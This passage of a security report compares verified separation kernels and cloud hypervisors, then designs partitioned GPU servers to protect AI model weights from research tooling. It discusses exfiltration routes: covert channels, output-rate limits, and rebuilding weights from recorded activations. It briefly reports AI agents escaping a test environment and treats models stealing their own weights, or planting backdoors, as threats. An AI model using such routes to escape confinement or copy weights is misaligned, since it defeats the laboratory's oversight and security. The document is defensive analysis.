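Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". Researchers at Columbia University had already made a similar claim for their system, SeKVM, which Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* describes as the first to guarantee the security of cloud virtual machines by mathematical proof. Amazon Science's narrower claim, that Nitro's hypervisor is the first verified one deployed in a commercial cloud, is easier to defend.

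Google has gone further than AWS in outside evaluation, though for a different kind of computer. Its protected KVM (pKVM) keeps selected data on Android devices safe even if an attacker takes over the operating system. In August 2025, Google announced that pKVM had reached Level 5 of SESIP, a scheme for evaluating connected devices (*Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*, 2025). DEKRA, an independent testing company, carried out the evaluation. SecurityWeek quotes a description of Level 5 as resistant to "highly skilled, knowledgeable, well-motivated, and well-funded attackers" who may have inside knowledge. The attacker in the PikeOS 5.1.3 evaluation was similar. But the pKVM certificate covers software on phones, so it gives an AI laboratory little assurance about a server.

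Hyper-V, at least in the conventional form that AWS describes, is further from a separation kernel because its parent partition has privileged access to the hardware. AWS also says that Hyper-V needed extensive changes after L1 Terminal Fault, and that Nitro's design was already immune. AWS competes with Microsoft, but work by Hertogh and colleagues on leaks between virtual machines supports the claim about Nitro.

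### The same tests for both

| Test | Certified separation kernels | AWS Nitro with the Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted code | The kernel, the code for its board and any privileged drivers | The engine, plus the Controller, cards and their firmware |
| Configuration | Mostly fixed before boot | Changes whenever a customer starts or stops a machine |
| Flows between compartments | Only those on the engineer's list | Isolation in the engine; the customer's network settings decide the rest |
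| Timing channels | A strict timetable on one core, if the engineer chooses it | Dedicated cores; smaller machines may share a cache |
| Independent evaluation | Common Criteria, including attacks by the evaluators | A design review from 2023, before the engine existed |
| Proofs | A model of the kernel for INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS | Code for the core operations |
| GPUs | None in the evaluations | The hypervisor can assign them, but the proofs don't cover it |
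| Scale | Single boards, mostly with few cores | Up to 192 cores per virtual machine, across a public cloud |

AWS is ahead on proofs and scale but behind on independent evaluation. It also handles the conflict between patching and certification better, because it can replace the whole hypervisor while customers' machines keep running, and Saidi says it will maintain the proofs as it adds features.

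The AWS proof doesn't cover the machines a laboratory would most want to protect. According to AWSInsider (2024), AWS said its ban on staff access applied to GPU machines such as the P5 and machines with its own Trainium AI chips. Those GPU machines predate Graviton5, so they do not have the Isolation Engine. Even on a Graviton5 server with a GPU, the unverified device code would be responsible for confining the GPU.

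### Tenants and flows

The two designs differ most in their purpose. Cloud customers sharing a server normally have no reason to exchange data inside it, so the ideal policy is complete isolation. A MILS designer expects compartments to cooperate and wants to control exactly how. AWS recognises the difference. Every Nitro machine protects customers from the cloud operator, and AWS offers Enclaves separately to let customers divide their own work into more and less trusted parts.

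Suppose a laboratory puts the earlier W, G and T (weights, guard and research tooling) in three rented virtual machines. The Isolation Engine stops T from reading W's memory, but it doesn't stop W from sending the weights to T over the network. The laboratory has to prevent that in its virtual network settings.

On INTEGRITY-178B, adding a route from W to T requires halting the machine and loading a new image. In a cloud, an administrator with the right permissions can add one remotely, without restarting anything. A thief who stole that administrator's password and login token could open the route without finding a flaw in the hypervisor. The laboratory could require two people to approve every change, but that rule would be in its account settings, outside the part that AWS has proved correct.

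AWS could narrow the gap by letting a customer lock the list of permitted flows when a group of machines starts, and by including that list in the signed report of what is running. The Nitro Cards already process all the network traffic, so they would be a natural place to enforce the list.

### What a renting laboratory takes on trust

A laboratory that rented these machines would first have to trust AWS's hardware and firmware. AWS designed the cards, the Controller and the security chip, and neither the proof for the engine nor NCC Group's review covers the cards' firmware. AWS also signs the software and can replace it while the laboratory's machines are running. Redford and Kuan found that the release process would stop a single malicious engineer from adding code. They did not assess whether it would stop a state that had recruited several engineers, and the attacker described in the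 SL5 draft has the means to attempt that.

Attestation doesn't remove this dependence. It can show that an enclave started with the right code, but that evidence ultimately depends on AWS's own chips. If a thief had compromised those chips, the report could still look correct.

AWS is also responsible for physical access. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes two-factor checks, escorts for visitors and audited access logs. These are sensible controls, but a customer can't watch the staff or inspect the server for tampering, as it could in its own building.

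Finally, AWS has written its limits on staff access into its service terms, so a customer could sue if AWS broke them. The right to sue is some help to a bank whose records leak, but much less to a laboratory whose weights a foreign government has already copied.

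## Why did separation kernels stay in defence and avionics?

The AWS Isolation Engine reached customers 45 years after Rushby described the separation kernel. For most of that time, vendors sold separation kernels mainly to makers of aircraft, military radios and other embedded equipment, while offices and data centres ran other systems. Ordinary computers change faster than evaluators can examine them, and few buyers outside government would pay for assurance they couldn't see. These two obstacles were probably more important than the cost of evaluation, which is the usual explanation. Evaluations are expensive, but a buyer with costly machines, or many cheap ones, could have afforded one.

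### The price of a certificate

David Kleidermacher, then the chief technology officer of Green Hills, said the 2008 INTEGRITY-178B certification cost "millions of dollars" but wouldn't give an exact price (Schnakenburg, 2009, *An interview with Green Hills Software's CTO David Kleidermacher*). He said the government had paid at least part of it. The evaluation ran from 2005 to September 2008.

Some of that time had little to do with the kernel. The SKPP had to pass a review before anyone could certify a product against it, and it passed only in 2007, about two years after the INTEGRITY evaluation began. Kleidermacher described the biggest challenges as "political and bureaucratic". A later vendor with a finished profile might have needed less time.

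Most vendors would have had a harder start than Green Hills. In its press release announcing the certificate, Green Hills Software (2008) quoted a warning from the Common Criteria that EAL4 is probably the highest level a vendor can economically reach with an existing product. Windows and Linux stopped at about that level. Green Hills had designed INTEGRITY for a high-level evaluation from the beginning. According to Kleidermacher, its competitors had given up on certifying their old products and were writing new ones. A new kernel also starts without the drivers and applications that make an old one useful.

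Proving the code itself correct would add to the cost. Heiser puts the seL4 proof at 11 person-years, which comes to about $390 per line of C at an assumed $300,000 per person-year. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes human-written proofs as affordable only for "landmark artifacts and little else".

These sums are large for a software company but may be small for its customers. Suppose that evaluating a kernel on one type of machine costs $10 million. The other figures in this table are also rough assumptions:

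| Buyers | Machines of one type | Price of each | Evaluation cost per machine | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fighter programme | 1,000 | $100 million | $10,000 | 0.01% |
| Offices with secure PCs | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 100% |
| An AI laboratory with 20,000 GPUs | 2,500 | $400,000 | $4,000 | 1% |

The evaluation would add little to the cost of the fighter programme but would double the price of the PC. If the vendor sold a million secure PCs, though, the evaluation would add only $10 to the cost of each. Cost therefore kept separation kernels out of offices only if few offices wanted them or the vendor had to repeat the evaluation too often.

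### A new evaluation for each machine

Kleidermacher didn't expect repeat evaluations to be a problem. He said the first certification was about 99% of the work, and he planned many "delta certifications" for the same kernel on other hardware. The formal proofs would carry over, and evaluators would re-examine parts such as device drivers.

This worked at first, since NIAP soon accepted the fighter programme's board. The public record shows no further extensions, although Kleidermacher warned that Green Hills might not announce them all. He was probably right about embedded boards, because INTEGRITY's evaluated software had no device drivers and so little had to be redone when the board changed. On the commodity platforms that troubled the NSA, parts change most often, and evaluators would have had to re-examine many drivers after each change.

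Aircraft makers also have reason to keep the same hardware for years, because they have to satisfy safety regulators about any change. A three-year evaluation is tolerable for a computer that will fly for twenty years, but most office PC models would be discontinued before it finished.

### Splitting up the applications

The kernel is only part of what a customer pays for. Galois, a US company that specialises in formal methods, used government small-business research funding to try to reduce the costs of using separation kernels. Its project page, *Separation Kernel*, describes both the cost per unit and the cost of writing applications as "prohibitive". The page gives no figures, and Galois had a reason to emphasise the costs it was trying to reduce.

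The HACMS helicopter illustrates the development costs of using a separation kernel, since Boeing's engineers had to split up the mission software before the kernel was of any use. A kernel vendor can spread the cost of an evaluation over all its customers, but not the cost of this work, because every application has to be split differently.

Galois proposed a prototyping system built from open-source Linux components. Developers could write and demonstrate a partitioned application on Linux before choosing a separation kernel and hardware. A team could test its design cheaply, and vendors would have to compete for the final sale. The team would still have to decide which parts to trust and how they should communicate.

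### Green Hills's offer to businesses

On 17 November 2008, Green Hills announced its certificate and launched a subsidiary, INTEGRITY Global Security, to sell to businesses. INTEGRITY would run Windows or Linux unmodified in virtual machines and keep critical software in separate partitions, which avoided most of the work of rewriting software for the kernel. Green Hills suggested using it for safe web browsing on corporate PCs, for protecting company servers and for "unhackable" copy protection. It also hoped to sell to governments that wanted to handle several classification levels on one laptop or desktop.

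Suppose an employee browses the web in one copy of Windows and opens company documents in another. If a malicious website took over the first copy, the kernel would stop it from reading the documents in the second. The company gets this protection without rewriting any software. But the employee will soon want to move a downloaded file into the second copy, and the file may carry the attack with it. To prevent this, the company would need a guard that can recognise a malicious file, which is much harder to build than one that checks the format of a short message. Someone also has to maintain two copies of Windows.

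The EAL6+ certificate didn't apply to this product, because an office PC has an Intel or AMD processor and needs many drivers. Businesses would have paid for the kernel's reputation and received a machine that nobody had evaluated at that level.

Companies buying PCs would also have had trouble judging the claims. The proof covered a model of the kernel, not the code itself, yet Kleidermacher told Schnakenburg that "every line of kernel code has been mathematically analyzed". A specialist could have found the discrepancy, but most of these companies don't employ one. A rival with a much weaker product could make claims that sounded just as good to them, so a vendor that spent millions on assurance couldn't easily charge more for it.

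Even among Green Hills's own customers, certification did not solve this problem as intended. Kleidermacher said that many of them bought the ordinary commercial version of INTEGRITY because they knew it shared its kernel technology with the certified one. They wanted what he called the "pedigree" but didn't need the certificate. That helps sales of the ordinary version but reduces the incentive to pay for another evaluation.

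Kleidermacher expected contracts to start requiring EAL6+ now that a product had reached it. Such a requirement would have created the missing demand. The NSA withdrew the SKPP less than three years after he said this.

The European projects D-MILS and certMILS also used separation kernels outside defence, but both had public funding, so they are weak evidence that ordinary customers would pay for the kernels.

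### Government workstations

Officials and soldiers who work with several classification levels would seem to be ideal customers. They use what the US government calls cross-domain solutions, which are systems for viewing or moving data across the boundary between networks of different sensitivity. Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, in *vCDS*, a paper by US Air Force and university researchers, describe three designs:

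| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machines | One computer for each level, either side by side or sharing a keyboard and screen through a switch | Someone has to maintain several sets of equipment, and staff often carry data between them on removable devices |
| Partitioned workstation | One computer runs a virtual machine for each level | The security of every level depends on the host software |
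| Data diode | Hardware lets data flow in one direction only, usually from low to high | Nothing can return by the same route |

A partitioned workstation is the natural use for a separation kernel, but a designer can also build such a workstation on an ordinary hypervisor. Daughety and colleagues claim that existing cross-domain systems rely on trusted computing bases without any formal proofs. If so, even the customers with the strongest need for assurance often accepted much less than the SKPP required. The claim is hard to check because, as they also complain, outsiders can't see these systems' specifications or test results. It also seems too broad, since Green Hills says that INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, whose earlier version had a formally verified model, is part of a guard that met the NSA's "Raise the Bar" standards.

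In an office, separate machines are a strong alternative to a separation kernel. A second PC costs perhaps $1,000 and needs no evaluation of its kernel, whereas a second computer in a fighter adds weight, wiring and heat, and may not fit at all. Separation kernels are most valuable where there is no room for another computer, which probably explains why they stayed in defence and avionics as much as the cost of certification does.

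### The cross-domain market

Cross-domain systems still have a market because the US government writes the rules, tests the products and buys most of them. A vendor that passes the tests can expect customers who must take the results into account. The office products of 2008 had no buyers with that obligation.

The same arrangement has limited the technology's spread to other users. According to Daughety and colleagues, almost all users of these systems are defence and intelligence agencies, and the few companies that sell them elsewhere still follow the agencies' standards. The products are expensive, engineers have to redesign them for each new setting, and many work only in physically secured rooms. An AI laboratory that bought one might have to accept the government's approval without seeing the evidence for it.

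Existing products also send everything that crosses the boundary through a single checkpoint, which Daughety and colleagues say makes them ineffective for big data systems. They propose moving the computation to the data. Sensitive work would run in a hardware-protected region on top of seL4, next to the less sensitive system, so only the results would need to cross the boundary. They wrote the paper to present this design, and their prototype is weaker evidence than a product that has faced attackers.

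A laboratory guarding weights has less reason to object to a security check that slows outgoing data, because it wants little data to leave. The outbound cap in the SL5 draft slows outgoing data by design.

### An AI laboratory as a customer

AI laboratories differ from the office buyers of 2008 in ways that mostly favour high assurance. A few companies own most of the valuable weights. Each has thousands of nearly identical servers, so an evaluation might add only about 1% to the price of the hardware. A laboratory also bears much of the loss if someone steals its weights. It can hire experts to read a vendor's source code, so it could judge the evidence of security itself, without a public certificate or the bureaucracy that delayed Green Hills.

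AWS and Google have shown that verified isolation software can be economical outside defence. Both run it on ordinary processors, and neither had to persuade its customers to rewrite their programs. AWS designs the Graviton5 processor and owns the servers that use it, so it can start its proofs before the hardware arrives and spread their cost over its whole cloud. A laboratory that buys its GPUs from Nvidia has the scale to spread the cost but doesn't control the hardware.

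Time is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Nvidia releases a new generation of data centre GPUs about every two years, and an evaluation as long as INTEGRITY's would finish after the next generation had arrived. Even extending the PikeOS certificate to two small chips took about a year. A laboratory that waited for a similar extension would lose half of the two years in which its servers were the newest available. It could avoid some of the delay if the chip maker agreed to work with evaluators before release.

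RAND published two studies on these questions in 2026. *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, from June, asks whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' 2026 piece of the same title. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from August, proposes an SL5 facility for running trained models, built with strict partitioning, data diodes and formally verified communication between its parts. RAND argues that a developer could build one today with proven technology.

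That judgement about feasibility is encouraging, but the design avoids the problem of changing software by using only software chosen in advance. It also limits outside connections and physical access to the building. RAND accepts that these constraints rule out general use and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. High-assurance computing for AI might then start with much the same customers as the separation kernel.

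### Cheaper proofs

AI systems could change part of this calculation by making verification faster. Metz's New York Times article *Cyber Defence* describes start-ups, including &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, that are building AI systems to verify software with the programming language Lean. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and the start-ups hope to do it in hours or days. Metz also notes that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove mathematics.

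*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* goes further, claiming that at the speed AI systems write code, formal verification saves effort overall. The claim is based on the experience of one formal-methods specialist, who acknowledges that others may not get the same results.

Faster proofs would help most with repeated work. People who verify software by hand have to redo much of the work when requirements change, which is a large part of why new hardware is expensive to certify. If an AI system could repair a kernel's proof overnight for each new processor, the two-year hardware cycle would matter much less. Government demand may also grow. In a conference presentation, Shull (2026) quotes a US Senate Armed Services Committee report that mentions formal methods in connection with cyber threats to Defense Department systems.

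But a proof also needs a precise description of what the hardware does. Nvidia keeps its GPU firmware closed and leaves many registers undocumented. An AI system can't prove that a kernel controls such a device correctly if nobody outside Nvidia knows how the device behaves. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on GPUs may be able to get that information under contract, though no buyer of a $1,000 office PC could have.

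## Could weight-handling code be partitioned from research tooling?

A laboratory could put weight-handling code and research tooling in separate partitions, but how well this would work depends on the work being done. A fixed policy on what data can pass between partitions suits serving a finished model. It suits reinforcement learning less well, because the training code keeps changing, and interpretability least, because researchers want to look at more data than the weights contain.

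### Six partitions on one server

The following design is a constructed example, not a description of any laboratory's system. It assumes a GPU server with a separation kernel, an IOMMU and a disk that holds an encrypted copy of the weights. A hardware limiter on the network cable enforces the outbound cap whatever the software does. The kernel runs six partitions:

- The loader obtains the decryption key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the runtime.
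- The runtime holds the plaintext weights, the GPU driver and the program that runs or trains the model.
- The guard checks everything that leaves the runtime.
- The experiment partition runs research tooling, on its own processor cores and, if necessary, its own GPU.
- The scheduler starts jobs and operates the disk and the network card.
- The logging partition keeps records for staff to read.

The flow policy is as follows:

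| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Loader | Encrypted weights and an encrypted key |
| Loader | Scheduler | A signed start-up report, and requests for more data |
| Loader | Runtime | Plaintext weights |
| Scheduler | Runtime | Prompts, training data and signed programs |
| Runtime | Guard | Outputs and status messages |
| Guard | Scheduler | Approved outputs and status messages |
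| Scheduler | Experiment | Researchers' code and approved outputs |
| Experiment | Scheduler | Job requests and results |
| Loader, guard, scheduler, experiment | Logging | Records |

Six partitions have 30 possible one-way routes between them, and this policy permits 12. The only route out of the runtime leads to the guard. The runtime can't write to the log, because a crash report can include a copy of the program's memory, which here would contain weights. The guard would pass on an error code instead, which would make faults harder to diagnose.

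The server would start up in this order:

1. The hardware signs a report on the kernel, the configuration and the loader.
2. The loader sends the report to a key server elsewhere in the laboratory, which compares it with approved values.
3. Two members of staff approve the release. Thiergart and colleagues ask for this kind of dual approval for operations on protected weights.
4. The key server encrypts the key so that only this loader can read it, and sends it back.
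5. The loader decrypts the weights into memory that the runtime can read, then wipes the key.
6. The kernel starts the experiment partition.

The key is removed before any research code runs, so that code can't observe the loader's use of the cache. Anthropic describes a similar principle for confidential inference, where only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read the data. The runtime still needs plaintext weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is not yet fast enough for AI models.

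To keep the weights in, the laboratory has to trust the processor and its firmware, the IOMMU, the kernel, the configuration, the loader, the guard and the key server. It doesn't have to trust the scheduler, which handles only encrypted weights and approved outputs. The runtime holds the weights unencrypted, like the red side of the encrypting radio. If a thief took over the GPU driver there, the laboratory would rely on the small guard to stop a bulk theft. This assumes that the runtime has no covert channel to another partition.

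### Serving a fixed model

When a model answers users' questions, only the runtime needs the weights. The scheduler sends each prompt to the runtime, and the answer comes back through the guard. The same signed program can run for months, so the laboratory would need to change the configuration only for a new model or a patch. It could remove the experiment partition entirely. Serving is the clearest example of RAND's (2024) observation that most uses of weights don't require flexible read access to all of them, so an interface that resists copying can protect them.

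The guard can't detect whether an answer hides stolen weights, because a malicious runtime could encode them in its choice of words, but it can limit how much data an answer could hide. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the runtime sends each token as a 17-bit number. An account that receives 50 tokens a second gets at most 850 bits per second, so leaking a terabyte would take about 300 years. With 10,000 accounts combined, it would take about 11 days. The guard therefore has to limit the total output rate across accounts as well as the rate for each one.

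The output format also matters because a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it produces one. For a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per probability, the full list takes up 200 KB, nearly 100,000 times as much as the chosen token. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests returning only the most likely tokens, withholding the model's intermediate reasoning, adding noise and watching for patterns of queries that suggest an attempt to copy the model.

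The static policy works well here until the service outgrows the outbound cap, which no flow policy can fix.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The runtime needs the weights to generate attempts and make the adjustments. The tasks and the scoring program don't need the weights, so they can run in the experiment partition. Researchers can then change the tasks and scoring freely without touching weight-handling code.

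Suppose a model is asked to repair a faulty program. The runtime sends the model's proposed repair through the guard to the experiment partition, which runs and tests it and returns a score. Nobody reviews the repair before it runs, but this is tolerable because the kernel prevents the experiment partition from accessing the weights.

The guard has to allow a lot of text through. A server generating 20,000 tokens a second would send 340 kbit/s, which is more than the 250 kbit/s cap calculated earlier. This is acceptable on one host because the text stays inside the server and only traffic on the cable counts towards the cap. If the scoring ran outside the Weight Enclave, the text from 100 such servers would come to 34 Mbit/s, and a thief who could use all of it could remove a terabyte in less than three days.

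Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting systems that need this much data inside the enclave. But they allow only tested and signed code there, and they want AI models to run experiments outside it, in confined environments with few privileges. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks fits neither arrangement. The code the model writes is unsigned, so it can't run inside, and at scale the model produces too much text to send outside. Compression would reduce the volume, but probably not enough.

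The policy also breaks when a researcher wants to change the training program itself, because that program handles the weights. On a kernel like INTEGRITY-178B, where the applications are part of the boot image, each change would require a restart. If a restart took 15 minutes and the team made ten changes a day, the servers would be idle about 10% of the time. The scheduler could deliver signed programs to a running server instead, but someone would still have to review ten changes a day to code that can read the weights, and a hurried reviewer might miss a backdoor.

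Engineers could reduce the number of reviews by keeping the training program fixed and letting researchers choose its settings. A researcher could then change the scores, the learning rate or the mixture of tasks without another review. A new training method would still need new code.

Training changes the weights, so the laboratory has to save a copy regularly, but the policy above has no route from the runtime to the disk. The engineer could add a route to the loader, which would encrypt the weights and pass them to the scheduler. But the loader would then have to keep a key throughout the run, while research code was active on the same processor. It would also become a second path that bypasses the guard, so it would have to encrypt every byte it sent. The encrypted copies would have to stay on the server's disk or leave on physical media, since sending one terabyte under the cap would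 take a year.

The flow policy doesn't control what the training data contains. An attacker could plant examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour, and the kernel would deliver them because the policy allows data to pass from the scheduler to the runtime. In the SL5 draft, outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software there screens it, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

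### Reading a model's activations

Interpretability researchers study activations, the internal values that a model calculates while it processes text. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte values per token, the activations for one token take up 2 MB, about a million times as much as the token itself. Sending them out under a 250 kbit/s cap would take 64 seconds. The activations for 500,000 tokens, roughly the length of a few novels, would take up a terabyte, as much as the model.

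Activations can also reveal the weights. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of values $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get a new list $y$. If a researcher records $x$ and $y$ for as many tokens as $x$ has entries, and puts the recordings side by side as the columns of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, then:

$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

This works if the recorded lists are independent of each other, which varied text would normally ensure, and it is exact apart from rounding errors. With 10,000 values per list, $W$ has 100 million entries and takes up 200 MB, while $X$ and $Y$ together take up 400 MB. A guard that approved activations because they were not weights would therefore let a thief recover the weights. A limit on volume still works against this method, since the thief has to remove twice as much data as by copying $W$ directly.

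The guard could safely approve a short summary, such as a chart or a list of the words that most strongly activate some part of the model. It couldn't reliably tell whether a large table of numbers was a research result or a disguised piece of $W$, so it would again have to rely on size.

The analysis program therefore has to go to the data. Thiergart and colleagues place interpretability inside the Weight Enclave and ban interactive coding there. The ban makes sense for security, but it slows exploratory research, where one result often determines the next question. If an investigation took 20 steps, and testing and signing each new program took a day, an afternoon's work could take 20 days. Researchers could develop their programs on a less sensitive model, which the draft allows outside the enclave, and have each program signed once it worked. This is probably the best available compromise,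 although some behaviour may appear only in the most capable model.

With a separation kernel, the engineer could instead move the guard between the experiment partition and the scheduler. The runtime would send activations straight to the experiment partition, where the researcher's unsigned code could analyse them. The experiment partition would lose its direct routes to the scheduler and the log, so results could leave only through the guard. This policy could stay fixed while the analysis code changed every hour.

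Because activations reveal weights, the experiment partition would then be as sensitive as the runtime, and the laboratory would be relying on the kernel, the guard and the cap instead of code review. The SL5 draft would not permit this arrangement. The arrangement would also conflict with the policy for reinforcement learning, so the server would have to restart whenever it switched between experiments and reinforcement learning.

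### If the experiment partition is hostile

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment, so a laboratory can't assume that experiment code will stay where its designers put it. Guo and Tomlinson regard AI agents as potential insiders because the agents act autonomously. They also warn that malicious code can break out of containers and virtual machines, which laboratories use to confine agents. Thiergart and colleagues list models that try to steal their own weights as a threat, but their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at such models.

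Suppose hostile code controls the whole experiment partition of the original design. It can't read the runtime's memory, add a route or use the runtime's GPUs. If it uses up its own memory or processor time, only its own work suffers. It still has four ways to make progress:

- It can call the kernel with unexpected inputs and look for a flaw. The helicopter's camera partition gave the HACMS attackers a similar starting point, and they failed, but they had only weeks to try.
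- It can send prompts through the scheduler that exploit a bug in the runtime.
- It can question the model repeatedly and use the answers to train an imitation.
- It can receive data through a covert channel, if something in the runtime is sending.

Hostile code in the experiment partition can't steal the weights through a covert channel unless the runtime sends them. The model normally can't make the runtime do this, even if the same model wrote the hostile code. It computes with its weights but can't read them as data, and it can influence the runtime only through the tokens it chooses. To send out the weights, it would need a flaw in the program that processes those tokens. The laboratory should therefore keep that program very simple and, for example, never let the runtime execute anything the model writes.

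If the attacker did find such a flaw, the runtime could bypass the guard and pass weights to the experiment partition by varying its traffic on the memory bus. The limiter on the cable would still slow the theft, but only if research tooling on the server were held to the same low limit. That limit would work for scoring programs, which mostly return numbers to the runtime, but not for a researcher who needed to send large files elsewhere.

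The limiter doesn't prevent sabotage. Hostile code that took over the kernel could damage the weights, falsify the scores or plant a backdoor in the model without sending anything out.

### Three published designs

The SL5 draft isolates the code that handles weights within a group of machines, RAND's plan for secure inference data centres within a facility, and a proposed device called the secure weight module within the device itself.

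Two controls define the Weight Enclave. SC-7(21) requires isolation of every system that needs direct access to protected weights, including those for training and interpretability. SC-32 requires each enclave to be a separate physical and logical domain, enforced through physical isolation, separate networks and access controls. Enclaves may not have direct network connections to each other. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Neither control requires a separation kernel, but a laboratory could use one inside an enclave.

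RAND's data centres would run only trained models, with data diodes between their parts. A facility that answers questions would need at least two diodes, one for incoming questions and one for outgoing answers. A diode carries no acknowledgements, which removes the return signal that worried Rushby. But the sender can't tell whether a message has arrived, so it would have to send extra data to let the receiver repair errors.

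RAND also wants the whole system to have as few features as possible, from the overall concept down to the circuits. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similar approach, probably from an earlier stage of the same work, as Comer is at RAND. Comer and Young used a safety engineering method that starts with the losses a designer must prevent rather than a list of attacks. They listed every step in the data centre's work, removed as many steps and features as they could, and then decided what each remaining component had to do. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few people on site and a service that can tolerate delays.

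Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". This is a reasonable criticism of the six-partition server, which keeps an ordinary processor, GPU driver and network card and is meant to contain them. But their alternative doesn't allow most research. RAND's summary of the alternative's design doesn't mention a separation kernel.

Gekker and colleagues propose the most radical design, a secure weight module that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant device, with no operating system kernel, hypervisor or driver. Users could reach the module only through a small set of functions enforced by the hardware. The weights would go into a write-once store. A separate memory would hold inputs, intermediate values and outputs, and only fixed pathways would connect the two.

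This amounts to a flow policy built into a chip. The design includes "temporal partitioning of bus access", which would give users of the bus fixed turns, like partitions in a major frame. A purpose-built chip could close the memory-bus channel that Ge and colleagues left open. It would also be easier to verify than a GPU because it is simpler.

The module is still a proposal. Gekker and colleagues expect it to be several years from production and cite estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance against states. They aim for a slowdown of less than 10%. Even a perfect module would not stop someone from collecting the model's outputs to imitate it, which they call an open problem.

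| | Weight Enclave | RAND's inference data centre | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, with signed code and limited output | No | No, because the weights can't change |
| Interpretability | Yes, with signed code | Only analyses chosen in advance | Only if the hardware offers it |
| Separation kernel | Optional | Not mentioned in RAND's summary | None, since there is no operating system |
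| Availability | Needs accelerators with features that current ones lack | Now, according to RAND | Several years away |

All three designers prefer physical boundaries to a software boundary within a general-purpose server. The two designs with the strongest isolation also support the least research, so they avoid the problem of research tooling rather than solve it.

### One host or two

The best argument for separate hosts is that they remove every channel inside a shared processor. A thief who controlled both machines would have to send data through a cable, where a simple device can count it. The laboratory could patch or restart the research machine without disturbing the model. A second server without GPUs might cost $20,000, or 5% of the $400,000 assumed earlier for a GPU server. For most tasks the extra delay would be negligible, because a message crosses a data centre in a small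 fraction of a millisecond and a model often takes seconds to write an answer.

Partitioning a host is most useful for code that can't be moved to another machine. Every GPU server needs its own network driver, weight loader and health monitor. On an ordinary server, a flaw in any of these could expose the weights or the key. AWS moved such work onto cards it designed itself, but that would be difficult for a laboratory that buys its servers. A separation kernel could put these components in separate partitions on existing hardware.

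Partitions could also help with reinforcement learning, where the scoring code needs more data than the cap allows out. That code could run next to the runtime if everything on the server stayed behind the limiter. A covert channel between the partitions would then matter much less. A second machine inside the enclave would give better protection against sabotage, but the SL5 draft's ban on unsigned code would apply there too.

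A laboratory should therefore run research tooling that needs a fast connection to the outside on separate hosts from the weights, even if its kernel is excellent. Tooling that can work behind the cap could share a host with the weights, if the laboratory accepts the risk of sabotage. The case for sharing a host would be stronger after a HACMS-style test on a GPU server.
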